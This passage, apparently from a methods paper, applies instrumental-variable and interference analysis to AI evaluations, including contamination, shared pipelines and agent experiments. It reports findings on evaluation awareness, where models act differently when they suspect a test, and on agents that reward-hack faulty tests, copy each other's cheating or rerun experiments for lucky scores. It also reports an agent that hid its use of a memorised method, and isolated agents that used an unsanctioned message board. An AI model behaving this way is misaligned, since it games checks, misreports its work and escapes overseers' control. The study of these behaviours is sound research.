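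In the arithmetic example, the leak added 2 points. If the correction to each arm has an error of 1.8 points and the two errors are independent, the difference between the arms could have an error of about 2.5 points. Spiking is therefore useful for correcting a large leak, but it may be too imprecise for one small enough for a laboratory to overlook.

### Random insertion as an instrument for memorisation

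Wei and colleagues use random insertion to calibrate a detector, and Singh calls LeakScale an "instrument" in the sense of a measuring device. But random insertion can also be an instrumental variable, the sense used for tools and prompts. Z is whether the laboratory inserts a test item, D is whether the model memorises it, and Y is whether the model answers it correctly. Memorisation is the uptake here, although it was the source of bias in the arithmetic experiment.

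The laboratory can't assign memorisation, because a model doesn't retain every item it is trained on and may have memorised others from copies elsewhere on the web. Suppose the laboratory inserts a random half of a test into the training data. The model can recite 40% of the inserted items and none of the rest. It answers 70% of the inserted items correctly and 50% of the rest. The Wald ratio is 20 / 0.4 = 50 points, which should be the effect of memorisation on items that the model memorises only if they are inserted.

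Exclusion requires that an inserted item has no effect unless the model memorises it. This is doubtful when D is binary, because a model that can't recite a solution may still remember the final answer or the method. If such partial memory adds 5 points on the 60% of inserted items that the model can't recite, it accounts for 3 of the 20 points, and the effect among memorised items is 17 / 0.4 = 42.5 points. The results from a single copy of MATH suggest that partial memory is common, since prediction error fell long before the models could reproduce solutions.

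The no-interference assumption can also fail, as in the theorem example, if an inserted question helps the model answer a held-out one. This is less of a problem for Singh's tasks because the answers are arbitrary, so learning one doesn't help the model answer another.

### Models that recognise a test

Information about a test can change a score even when the model has never seen the questions. Some models notice that a prompt looks like a test and behave differently. If training changes how often a model notices, it can change the measured behaviour without altering what the model can do, or how it behaves elsewhere. Let r₁ and r₀ be the rates of recognition in the two arms, and let δ be the change in the score when a model recognises the test. Recognition then adds

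γ = δ(r₁ − r₀).

Training seems to change r. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models, including the Olmo 3 family, whose developers publish versions from each stage of training. They found a direction in the models' activations that separates test prompts from ordinary conversations. It was present after the first stage of training and separated the two better after fine-tuning on example answers. The larger Olmo model showed some sign of suspecting a test in 0.9% of its answers before fine-tuning, 3.4% after it, and 6.1% in the final version trained to reason. Most of these signs were weak or ambiguous, and a model that writes out its reasoning has more chances to mention a suspicion. The direction may also reflect the style of benchmark questions rather than a belief about being tested.

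A laboratory can't reliably control for test recognition by reading what a model writes. Heidari and colleagues found that the correlation between the internal and written measures of recognition never exceeded 0.19. They also cite a case, reported by Anthropic, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

Evidence on δ is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested current models on hazardous instructions for robots. Where the reasoning was visible, models suspected a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of episodes where the model kept controlling the robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which produced most of these cases, acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of its other episodes. But *SayDo* did not randomise suspicion, so the difference may arise because blatantly dangerous instructions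 both look like tests and are easier to refuse. In one episode, the model poured a liquid after suspecting a test and guessing that the evaluators wanted it to do so.

Experiments that manipulate whether a model recognises a test don't settle the matter. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes several, with differing results. Schoen and colleagues changed how often a model acted covertly by adding or removing thoughts about being tested. Abdelnabi and Salem found effects whose size and direction varied between models, and Knecht and colleagues found small effects at most in open reasoning models.

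If the 15-point gap for DeepSeek were entirely causal, a training change that raised recognition from 10% to 50% would lower the measured rate of unsafe actions by 0.4 × 15 = 6 points. The model would be no safer in ordinary use, but a study of whether a dataset teaches caution would attribute those 6 points to caution.

### When a newer model already knows the answer

Leakage can also happen because time passes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which agents try to invent a method for improving a trained model. The test compares their results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 GPU-hours. Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's achieved no real improvement.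 Both agents also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, which is another way to raise L.

Newer models became available before Epoch AI finished its report, and their training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial version of SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its write-up, but it had searched the code for that name. Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memory. Someone looking only at the scores could easily have credited the improvement to a greater ability to invent.

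Knowledge of SDPO was not enough by itself. Claude Fable 5.1 also had it, but abandoned the method after several failed experiments, and Fable 5 still fell short of the original result when Epoch AI gave it the paper. Astra's score therefore probably reflects some skill at implementing a published idea, which counts as capability if the claim is about engineering but not if it is about invention. To separate this skill from knowledge of the method, Epoch AI could take a model that was not trained on the paper and provide the paper in a random half of its runs. The difference in scores between the halves would measure how much the knowledge adds for that model, though a newer model might make better use of it.

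## How do shared pipelines break independence?

Giving a paper to a random half of an agent's runs measures the paper's effect only if the laboratory compares the halves it originally drew and runs with the paper pass nothing on to runs without it. Either condition can fail when both halves share a pipeline, the software that filters data, restarts runs, stores results and marks answers. Independence fails if the pipeline changes which runs are in each half, or how a half is treated, in ways related to likely scores. Interference occurs if one run's assignment changes another run's score, which can happen even when assignment is random.

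### Filters, restarts and tuning

Suppose a laboratory randomly chooses 500 of 1,000 test questions to add to its training data, which already contains 200 of the 1,000. The model answers 90% of those 200 correctly and 50% of the others. Adding a question that isn't already in the data raises accuracy on it by 8 points. A filter that removes duplicates drops 100 of the 500 chosen questions because they are already in the data. If the laboratory compares the 400 questions it added with the 500 it didn't choose, the model's accuracy is 58% on both groups, and adding questions seems to have no effect.

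The laboratory can avoid this error by recording the assignment before the filter runs, then treating the filter as an ordinary case of incomplete uptake. All 500 chosen questions score 64.4%, which is 6.4 points more than the other 500. The filter let 80% of the chosen questions through, so the Wald ratio is 6.4 / 0.8 = 8 points, which is the true effect.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) used a similar filter more safely, dropping any test question that already appeared word for word in their training data before randomising the rest. This keeps the groups comparable, but the results apply only to questions that were not already in the data.

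Restarts can make a useless tool appear to help. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of its attempts, whether or not a tool is available. When the tool is available, 40% of failures end in an error message that the software mistakes for a crash, so the software restarts those attempts once. This reruns 20% of all attempts, and half of the reruns succeed, which raises the success rate from 50% to 60%. If the agent uses the tool on 60% of the attempts where it is available, the Wald ratio is 10 points divided by 0.6, or about 17 points instead of zero.

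Tuning one arm more than the other has a similar result. If a laboratory tries ten learning rates with a new dataset but keeps the default for the control runs, the gain from tuning looks like an effect of the dataset. Unlike the gain from picking a lucky seed, this gain may be real and persist on fresh questions. The laboratory has to give both arms the same tuning budget.

### When one unit's assignment changes another's score

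Units can interfere with each other through anything they share. The next table gives invented examples, in percentage points. The third column shows the difference between giving the change to every unit and giving it to none. The last column shows the difference between the arms when a random half of the units get the change.

| What units share | Example | Everyone against no one | Measured difference |
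|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Learning 500 theorems helps with the other 500 | 25 | 10 |
| Cache | A third of control answers are stored answers from the assigned arm | 12 | 8 |
| Memory | Agents given a hint write down what they learn, and the others read it | 20 | 8 |
| Messages | Agents told about a bug warn half of the others, who then do equally well | 16 | 8 |
| Judge | A judge picks the better of two answers, one from each arm | 10 | 20 |

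In the first four rows, the control arm gets part of the benefit, which shrinks the difference. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes this problem in a field experiment on a video platform. The behaviour of users who got the new recommendations could feed into model components that also served the control users. Control recommendations would then shift in the same direction, so the experiment would underestimate the effect.

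The judge has the opposite effect because a win for one arm is a loss for the other. If the new prompt beats the old one in 60% of comparisons, the arms' win rates are 60% and 40%, a difference of 20 points. But against a fixed opponent using the old prompt, switching to the new prompt raises the win rate by only 10 points, from 50% to 60%.

The Wald ratio doesn't correct these errors. In the memory example, if 40% of agents act on the hint and no others can, the ratio should be 20 / 0.4 = 50 points but comes out as 8 / 0.4 = 20. If uptake spreads through the memory too, the first stage is also wrong, and the two errors may not cancel.

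### Ten experiments in one training run

Experiments that share a training run can also interfere with each other. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens while running ten experiments at once. One added made-up facts, another added mathematics problems, and another taught the model to repeat its prompt when it saw a trigger phrase. The ten together changed 1.8% of the tokens. Five of them repeated earlier studies and reproduced the main findings, which suggests that the experiments didn't badly disrupt each other. But a finding such as "more copies cause more memorisation" could be reproduced even with a fair amount of interference.

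Let Yᵢ(S) be the outcome of experiment i in a run that contains the set of experiments S. Bordt and Pawelczyk call the experiments independent if

Yᵢ({i}) has the same distribution as Yᵢ({i} ∪ T)

for every experiment i and every set T of the others. Despite the name, this is a no-interference condition, with experiments in place of units. Checking it in full for ten experiments would mean training with all 1,024 combinations, several times each.

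Their lower-compute test starts from a partly trained model. They train it for 100 more steps, replacing about 1% of the tokens with data from one experiment, then measure the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeat this for each experiment, and once with all the data together. They first tried the test on ten benchmarks that they expected to be related. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. A researcher who contaminated both benchmarks in one run could therefore attribute several points to the wrong one.

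The test found no significant effect of one experiment's data on another's outcome. The results were similar with a later checkpoint and with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. On benchmark questions outside the experiments, the model from the full run scored 55.15%, close to the original model's 55.51%.

The test can miss several kinds of interference:

- It mostly measures what experiment j does to outcome i when experiment i is absent. The definition concerns what j does when i is present. Only the run with all the data together tests this, and there several interactions could cancel.
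- Small interactions disappear in the noise. In the larger models, accuracy on the mathematics problems fluctuated by about 1 point without any change to the data. In the main run, the whole effect of repeating benchmark questions four times was only about 1 point.
- A hundred steps may not reveal an interaction that builds up over 100,000.
- One experiment removed particular texts from the whole of training to see whether the model could still complete them. The partly trained model had already seen those texts, so Bordt and Pawelczyk had to leave this experiment out of the test.

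The run also produced a result that looks like a case of unbalanced groups. In their contamination experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted groups of benchmark questions early in training, repeated at different rates up to 144 copies, and then trained on about 150 billion more tokens to see whether the model would forget them. At the end, the effect of contamination was still significant for the questions with the most and fewest copies, but not for those in between. Forgetting can't easily explain this pattern, and Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that the groups differed systematically.

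The difference could also be due to chance. With 90% intervals, if three groups have no effect and their errors are independent, there is a 27% chance that at least one looks significant. The original OLMo model trained without the inserted questions, so it can serve as a check. If it also scores a point higher on the group with the fewest copies than on the held-out questions, contamination didn't cause that difference, and subtracting it removes the imbalance.

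### Items that share a model

Items interfere with each other when a random half of them go into one training run, as in the theorem example. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) analyses this interference in tests of whether a model has memorised particular training items.

The difference between included and excluded items then estimates the effect of including one item alongside a random selection of the others. But testing more items doesn't necessarily make the estimate more accurate, because the quirks of a single model affect the results for all of them. To show that more items do improve accuracy, Even and colleagues have to assume that no single item changes the trained model's behaviour much.

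Interference can be negligible for broad categories and still matter for individual questions. Wei and colleagues inserted book and news passages, personal information and test questions into the same training run, then trained three smaller-scale models with one category each. The results for each category were the same whether it was inserted alone or with the others. But accuracy on some questions they had not inserted fell below that of a clean model. These questions came from WinoGrande, a benchmark built from pairs of nearly identical sentences, and accuracy was worst when the model had trained on the other sentence in the pair. If insertion raises accuracy on the inserted questions from 60% to 80% and lowers it on the others from 60% to 57%, comparing the two groups gives an effect of 23 points instead of 20.

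### Agents that copy each other

Agents can interfere with each other without sharing weights, because they can read each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the design and analysis of each experiment in advance. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so a correct solution would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy particular tests. An agent could honestly fail the test, report it, or cheat by making its code return the wrong answer that the test expected.

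Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, where submissions that passed the tests were labelled "accepted". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. But their teammates had already found a way to cheat on the same problem, so these agents were not a random sample. Vaid got stronger evidence by writing the record in advance. Adding one accepted cheat raised the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

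Some differences between teams and lone agents had causes other than interference. In the first round of one team experiment, 33% of agents cheated before they had any teammate's work to read. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents were given the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. The other agents could see the previous code of six neighbours, without labels. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

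This comparison probably exaggerates the influence of neighbours, because neighbours work on the same problem and agents cheat more on some problems than on others. On one of the two problems in the network experiment, nobody cheated in 3,055 sessions. If agents ignored each other, and 30% cheated on one problem and none on another, about 30% of agents with a cheating neighbour would still cheat, compared with 3% of the rest. But agents clearly copied each other too. On the problem where agents did cheat, the share who cheated rose in every round, from 11% to 30%, which a fixed difference between problems can't explain.

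If a laboratory randomised a prompt agent by agent in such a network, the prompt's effects could spread to the control arm. Separate sandboxes may not prevent this. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents in an OpenAI evaluation that were supposed to be isolated but communicated through an unsanctioned message board.

### Shared base models and shared seeds

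Units can also be related because they share a starting point. Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes 40 copies of one base model, with 20 randomly assigned to include a new dataset. The randomisation is sound, and the runs give 40 separate pieces of evidence about the dataset's effect on that base model. But they are closer to one piece of evidence about its effect on base models in general, because any peculiarity of the shared base model affects all 40 runs.

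*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) defines a treatment effect for one training recipe and treats its extension to other recipes as a separate claim. Effects can vary greatly between models. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's dependence test, the mathematics data raised accuracy on easy problems by 45.4 points in the smallest of three models, 18.2 in the next and 7.6 in the largest, mainly because the larger models were already good at these problems.

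If τ is the standard deviation of the true effect across base models, B is the number of base models tested and s is the standard error from run-to-run noise, then

standard error for a typical base model = √(τ²/B + s²).

With τ = 4 points and s = 1 point, an estimate from 40 runs on one base model has a standard error of 4.1 points. Dividing the 40 runs among five base models reduces the error to about 2.0 points. More runs on a single base model would lower only s, and the laboratory couldn't estimate τ from them. The same caution applies to Vaid's large sample, since 16,129 of the 20,111 agents were the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

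Shared seeds create a different kind of dependence. Bordt and Pawelczyk gave their experimental run the same initial weights and data order as the original OLMo model. Sharing a seed can make a comparison more precise, because some of the random variation cancels. If scores have a standard deviation of σ across seeds and paired runs have a correlation of ρ, the difference within a pair has a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 therefore halves the standard error compared with independent runs. The analyst has to compare the runs pair by pair to see this gain. But the correlation may be close to zero by the end of training, since Jordan found that changing one bit of the initial weights can matter as much as changing the seed.

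The number of seeds still limits what a laboratory can conclude. Twenty runs with the same seed in each arm might reveal little about other seeds. Reusing one control run for several comparisons is also risky. If that run scores 2 points below average, ten useless datasets will all tend to look 2 points better than the control, and their agreement will seem more convincing than it should.

### Isolating runs and randomising clusters

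A laboratory can prevent some interference by starting each run with an empty memory and cache, and by having the judge mark each answer separately. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), which compares two ways of presenting a theory to a language model, used 320 separate calls with no shared conversation or memory. The software issued each call at most once, which rules out selective restarts. The paper acknowledges that its data can't confirm there was no interference.

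The laboratory should keep failed runs in the analysis and decide in advance how to score them. Vaid left failed sessions out of the agent count, but few seem to be missing. In one condition, Vaid planned 160 agents and counted 155, none of which cheated. Even if the other five had all cheated, the rate would have been only 3%.

If agents have to work together, the laboratory can randomise whole teams or networks instead of individual agents, so that agents can influence their teammates without affecting the other arm. The experiment then measures the effect of giving the whole team the new prompt or tool, which is often what a developer wants to know. To measure how the change affects agents that don't receive it, the laboratory can give it to 25% of agents in some teams and 75% in others. If the agents without the change score differently in the two kinds of team, there is interference.

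The standard error then has to reflect the number of teams. With n agents in teams of m, and a correlation of ρ between teammates' scores, the effective sample size is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

In Vaid's networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% when honest agents posted warnings and 30% when they stayed silent. Each figure comes from 764 agents, but those agents were in only four networks, with 191 unplanted agents in each. If the correlation within a network were just 0.05, 764 agents would provide about as much information as 73 independent ones.

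A randomisation test shows the same thing without estimating a correlation. There are 70 ways to divide eight networks into two groups of four. Even if every network with warnings had less cheating than every network without them, the two-sided p-value would be 2/70, or 2.9%. Adding agents to each network couldn't lower it, but adding networks could.

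## What can still be concluded when the assumptions are in doubt?

Separate caches and whole-team randomisation remove some of the unintended ways that assignment can affect the score, but a laboratory can rarely be sure it has removed them all. Once the data are in, it can check for signs that an assumption has failed and calculate how badly the assumption would have to fail to change the conclusion. The calculation is usually more useful, because a false assumption can pass every available check.

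### The effect of assignment where uptake is impossible

If assignment affects the score only through uptake, it should have no effect on units where uptake is impossible. Van Kippersluis and Rietveld (2018), in *Beyond plausibly exogenous*, call checking this the zero-first-stage test. In one of their examples, economists used people's quarter of birth as an instrument for years of schooling, because the effect of compulsory-schooling laws depended on when in the year someone was born. Bound and Jaeger found that earnings also varied with quarter of birth among men born in the nineteenth century, whom those laws did not affect. Quarter of birth therefore seems to be related to earnings in some other way.

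As a test, a laboratory could offer its agent a code interpreter on tasks where code can't help, or block every call to it. Cho and Park's results for Qwen2.5-7B amount to a failed test of this kind, since the model's success rate fell by 65.8 points even though it never received a skill.

The laboratory has to define the group before assignment. Runs in which the agent happened to ignore the tool don't qualify, because they have the same selection problem as Hsu and colleagues' comparison of tasks where no team formed.

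Passing the test proves little. A hint in a tool's description might help with programming but not with history questions, so a test on history questions would miss the effect. The test also needs many runs. With a success rate near 50%, it takes about 9,800 runs in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a direct effect of 2 points. With 400 in each arm, the standard error is 3.5 points, so a null result is almost no evidence against an effect of that size.

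### Outcomes that uptake should not affect

Another check measures a different outcome on the same units. In the self-checking proofs example, the laboratory could ask the trained models for one-word answers, which leave no room to check any steps. If the proofs raise accuracy on these answers too, they have probably taught the models some mathematics directly. For a tool, the laboratory could score the part of each attempt before the agent could first call the tool.

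A difference in such an outcome doesn't always mean the instrument is invalid. Learning to check its steps during training might also have made a model better at mathematics, and its one-word answers would then improve because of uptake. Finding no difference rules out only the direct effects that would show up in that outcome. For example, familiarity with the format of long answers would raise the main score without affecting one-word answers.

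### Agreement between instruments

Several instruments for the same uptake should give the same Wald ratio if they are all valid and uptake has the same effect on every unit. Economists have tested this since the 1940s. Masten and Poirier (2018), in *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models*, list possible reasons for a rejection in the standard linear model: an instrument is confounded, an instrument affects the outcome directly, the effect of uptake differs between units, or the effect isn't linear. A rejection doesn't show which of these is responsible. Two prompts that lengthen reasoning on different questions could easily give different ratios even if exclusion holds for both.

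Agreement between the instruments' estimates doesn't prove that the instruments are valid either, because the estimates may all be biased by the same amount, as with the four datasets whose direct effects grew with uptake.

### The instrumental inequalities

Exclusion and monotonicity also restrict what a single experiment can show. An offered run that ignores the tool and succeeds must be a never-taker, because nobody can be an always-taker or a defier when uptake is one-sided. Under exclusion it would also have succeeded without the offer. The share of offered runs that succeed without using the tool therefore can't exceed the success rate in the other arm, and the same goes for failures:

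P(Y = y, D = 0 | Z = 1) ≤ P(Y = y, D = 0 | Z = 0) for y = 0 and y = 1.

When uptake is two-sided there is a matching pair for D = 1, with the arms reversed.

*Testing Exclusion and Shape Restrictions in Potential Outcomes Models* (Kaido and Ponomarev, 2026) gives a general method for finding such inequalities. The method is to list every result a unit could show in each arm, then mark which pairs of results, one from each arm, the same unit could show. If no unit could show both results in a pair, their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Here, no run could succeed without using the tool when offered it but fail when not offered it. These two results have probabilities of 16% and 50%, which add up to 66%, so the data pass this test.

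The data in the tool example could not have failed the test. Only 40% of offered runs ignored the tool, so even if all of those runs had succeeded, or all had failed, their share would have been below the 50% of control runs with the same outcome. The data would therefore have passed even if a hint had turned every one of the runs that ignored the tool from a failure into a success.

The inequalities are more useful when uptake is low and the success rate is close to 0% or 100%. Suppose that an agent solves 5% of some very hard tasks without the tool. When the tool is offered, the agent ignores it in 90% of runs and succeeds in 8% of those. Runs that succeed without using the tool then make up 7.2% of all runs where it was offered. This is more than 5%, so exclusion must be false if the figures are free of sampling error. But if half of the runs that use the tool succeed, the Wald ratio is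 72 points, which is within the possible range. The inequalities can therefore reveal a failure that the ratio doesn't. A ratio beyond ±100 points, like the −102 for Llama 3.3 70B, always breaks one of the inequalities, so they never miss a failure that an impossible ratio reveals.

Testing each kind of task separately makes a violation easier to detect, because results on the easy tasks no longer hide a violation on the hard ones. Kaido and Ponomarev found in simulations that using background variables in this way can substantially increase a test's power, but that some violations remain hard to detect. They also use their method to test for interference, checking in a trial of help for smokers whether treating one person affected that person's spouse.

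### Subtracting an assumed direct effect

A laboratory that can't rule out a direct effect can assume a value for it and see what remains. The effect of assignment is βπ + γ when effects are constant, so

β = (effect of assignment − γ) / π.

In the tool example, this is (6 − γ)/0.6. Conley, Hansen and Rossi turned this idea into a general method in 2012. The analyst chooses a range for γ, calculates an estimate and a confidence interval for each value, and reports the union of the intervals.

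| Assumed direct effect (γ) | Effect of using the tool | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| −2 points | 13.3 points | 6 to 21 |
| 0 | 10 | 3 to 17 |
| 1.6 | 7.3 | 0 to 15 |
| 3 | 5 | −2 to 12 |
| 6 | 0 | −7 to 7 |

If the direct effect γ is between 0 and 3 points, the estimated effect of using the tool is between 5 and 10 points, and the confidence intervals together run from about −2 to 17. The breakdown point is the smallest violation of an assumption that overturns a conclusion. For the conclusion that the tool has a positive effect, it is a direct effect of 6 points, which would reduce the estimate to zero. For the conclusion that the effect is statistically significant, it is only about 1.6 points.

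The breakdown point for an effect of zero is the effect of assignment, whatever the first stage. High uptake makes the estimate less sensitive to γ, but it doesn't change how large a direct effect is needed to reduce the estimate to zero. The first stage matters when the laboratory cares about some other threshold, c, because the breakdown point is then the effect of assignment minus πc. For example, if the tool is worth using only when it adds at least 5 points, the breakdown point is 6 − 0.6 × 5 = 3 points, and a larger direct effect would change the decision.

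Conley, Hansen and Rossi also allow the analyst to treat γ as a random quantity with a mean and a standard deviation. With a mean of 2 points and a standard deviation of 1, the estimate is (6 − 2)/0.6 = 6.7 points. Its standard error combines the sampling error of 3.7 points with the uncertainty about γ, which division by 0.6 raises to 1.7:

√(3.7² + 1.7²) ≈ 4.1 points.

The answer is less pessimistic than the full range, but only because the analyst has claimed to know which values of γ are likely.

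Van Kippersluis and Rietveld suggest taking γ from the zero-first-stage test. They reanalysed a study that used being Catholic as an instrument for attending a Catholic high school. The instrumental estimate was a 25.1 percentage point increase in the chance of graduating. But among pupils at state schools, almost none of whom went on to a Catholic high school, Catholics were also more likely to graduate. Subtracting that difference reduced the estimate to 1.2 points, with a standard error of 4.5.

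Van Kippersluis and Rietveld's other example shows why an insignificant result in the zero-first-stage test doesn't rule out a direct effect. Dutch mothers whose first two children were boys had 0.065 more children on average than those with a boy and a girl. With having two boys as the instrument, the estimated effect of an extra child on the logarithm of a mother's working hours was −0.235. The direct effect estimated in a zero-first-stage group was statistically insignificant, and the figures imply that it was only about −0.012. Correcting for it still shrank the estimate to −0.057, because the correction divides the direct effect by 0.065.

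The method requires the direct effect, γ, to be the same in the group where uptake is impossible as in everyone else. Van Kippersluis and Rietveld find this most believable when uptake is impossible by construction rather than by choice, and they propose adding some uncertainty about γ. But their rule of thumb seems to add too little. If the standard errors in the two groups are equal, it gives γ a standard deviation of only about 18% of the standard error of its estimate. A laboratory should include at least the full sampling error.

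### Bounding the effect on runs that ignore the tool

Instead of assuming a constant γ, the laboratory can place limits on δ₀, the average effect of the offer on runs that ignore the tool. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the effect of assignment among compliers:

E[Δ | complier] = (effect of assignment − (1 − π)δ₀) / π = (6 − 0.4δ₀) / 0.6.

If δ₀ is between 0 and 3 points, this effect is between 8 and 10 points. It falls to zero only if the offer raises the success rate of runs that ignore the tool by 15 points, from 25% to 40%.

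With no restriction on δ₀, the data still set limits. These runs succeed 40% of the time with the offer, and without it their success rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. So δ₀ is between −60 and +40 points, and the effect among compliers is between

(6 − 0.4 × 40)/0.6 = −16.7 points and (6 + 0.4 × 60)/0.6 = +50 points.

Counting successes confirms this. The control arm had 500 successes, and the 400 would-be non-users could account for anywhere from none to 400 of them. The 600 would-be users must then account for between 100 and 500, a success rate between 16.7% and 83.3%. With the offer, they succeed 66.7% of the time.

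These limits apply to the effect of the offer on runs that use the tool. Without assumptions about direct effects, the effect of use itself could be anywhere from −33.3 to +66.7 points, because the data don't show how those runs would have done if they had read the description but been unable to call the tool.

The earlier range of −10 to +30 points for the average effect of using the tool on every run depends on the exclusion assumption. If that assumption is in doubt, the range would be even wider.

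These limits are usually too wide to settle a decision, but they show how much of the 10-point estimate comes from the data and how much from the assumptions.

### How many runs would have to violate exclusion?

An average such as γ can be hard to judge. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (Duarte, 2026) instead uses the share of units that violate an assumption. A run violates exclusion if assignment would change its result even with its use of the tool held fixed. If at most a share θ of runs violate exclusion, the violations can raise or lower the effect of assignment on the success rate by at most θ, because each one can add or remove at most one success.

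In the tool example, with θ in percentage points, Duarte's limits are

(6 − θ)/0.6 and (6 + θ)/0.6

for values of θ up to 26. These are limits on the effect of use among compliers, averaged over the two assignments. If at most 3% of runs violate exclusion, the effect is between 5 and 15 points. Its sign is no longer certain once 6% of runs might violate exclusion.

This is more cautious than subtracting an average direct effect. If a tool's description turns 5% of runs from failure to success and another 5% from success to failure, the average direct effect γ is zero but the share θ is 10%. A laboratory can more easily connect the share to evidence if it can read the logs and estimate how often the description changed what the agent did. This is harder when agents sample their output, because the log of one attempt doesn't show what would have happened in that attempt under the other assignment.

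Duarte reanalyses an experiment in which some American voters got a message saying that their neighbours would learn whether they had voted. With the message as an instrument, voting in one election is estimated to raise the chance of voting in a later one by 12.4 percentage points, with confidence limits of 9.1 and 15.9. Even with almost 230,000 voters, the sign becomes uncertain if just 1.01% of them violate exclusion, for example because they remembered the message at the later election. After allowing for sampling error, Duarte can support the sign only if no more than 0.65% do. The figures imply that the message raised turnout by about 8 points in the first election and only about 1 point in the later one.

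Duarte's method can relax monotonicity in the same way. In the voting experiment, a defier share of 1.01% would also make the sign uncertain. A laboratory that compares two data orders or two prompts could use this version.

### Side effects and explained variance

Assignment often has several side effects, and it may be hard to combine them into one figure for γ. Cinelli and Hazlett, in *An Omitted Variable Bias Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Instrumental Variables*, describe an omitted side effect by how closely it is related to assignment and to the score. Let R²_Z be the share of the variation in assignment that the side effect accounts for, and R²_Y the share it accounts for of the variation in the score within the arms. Leaving it out changes the estimated effect of assignment by

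√(R²_Y × R²_Z / (1 − R²_Z)) × (standard deviation of the score within arms) / (standard deviation of assignment).

Suppose that in the tool experiment, 30% of runs offered the tool begin by writing a plan, compared with 20% of the other runs. If planning has a constant effect, it would have to raise the success rate by 60 percentage points to explain the whole 6-point effect of assignment. Equivalently, in the formula, planning has an R²_Z of 1.3% and would need an R²_Y of 27%. The formula can also give the maximum bias that several side effects could cause together.

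Cinelli and Hazlett summarise the result with a "robustness value", which is how large both shares would have to be, if equal, to overturn the conclusion. In the tool example, shares of 5.8% would reduce the estimate to zero, and shares of 1.6% would make it statistically insignificant. They propose no universal threshold and suggest comparing the omitted side effects with variables that the researchers did measure. Their example is a study that used living near a college as an instrument for education and estimated that each year of schooling raises wages by 13.2%. The robustness value is 0.67%. An omitted variable related to assignment and wages as strongly as living in a metropolitan area would make the result insignificant.

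They also calculate how large the t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) has to be if omitted variables may account for 1% of the variation in both assignment and score. The usual threshold of 1.96 rises to 2.28 with about 1,000 observations and to 12 with a million. A laboratory that runs a million attempts therefore needs a much larger t-statistic before it can rule out a small side effect as the explanation.

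A tool's description appears in every run where the tool is offered and in no others, so it tracks assignment perfectly. R²_Z is then 100%, and the formula gives no limit. The same is true of any wording shared by all the prompts in one arm. Cinelli and Hazlett accept that a single figure such as γ may suit a simple direct effect. Their method is better for side effects that vary within each arm, such as planning, the number of tokens left or the number of failed commands.

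*Quantifying Omitted Variable Bias in Nonlinear Instrumental Variable Estimators* (Yen, 2026) extends this kind of analysis to average effects among compliers. In a randomised job-training experiment, the first stage was robust to omitted variables, but the effects of assignment and of training were more sensitive. A laboratory should expect the same pattern, since its logs may show beyond doubt that offering the tool led to tool calls without showing why the score was higher.

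### When several datasets disagree

With several instruments, a laboratory can calculate how large the direct effects must be to explain why the instruments give different estimates. Suppose debugging logs raise the share of models that check their steps by 30 percentage points and the average score by 6 points, a ratio of 20. Self-checking proofs raise the share by 40 percentage points and the score by 14 points, a ratio of 35. If checking adds 20 points, the proofs have a direct effect of +6 points. If it adds 35, the logs have a direct effect of −4.5 points. For values in between, both datasets have direct effects, each smaller in size than the figure given for it here.

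Masten and Poirier call the set of these smallest reconciling violations the falsification frontier. The corresponding estimates form the falsification-adaptive set, which here runs from 20 to 35 points. With a single kind of uptake, this set always runs from the smallest to the largest of the single-instrument ratios, each calculated controlling for the other instruments. When each dataset has its own group of models, these are the Wald ratios against the group with no added data. Apfel and Windmeijer (2022) point out that the right set depends on how an instrument is invalid, and that controlling for the other instruments is appropriate when invalid instruments affect the outcome directly.

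The laboratory can calculate this set without choosing a value for γ. This is convenient but also a weakness, because the set contains the truth only if the violations are no larger than is needed to fit the data. Masten and Poirier call it optimistic. Noise widens the set, because a dataset with a weak first stage can give almost any ratio, so Masten and Poirier screen out instruments with a low F statistic.

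Geneticists have developed other ways to use instruments when some are invalid. In Mendelian randomisation, the instruments are genetic variants, which children inherit more or less at random from their parents. Researchers might use variants that raise cholesterol to estimate the effect of cholesterol on heart disease. Many variants also affect the body in other ways, so the exclusion assumption often fails for some of them.

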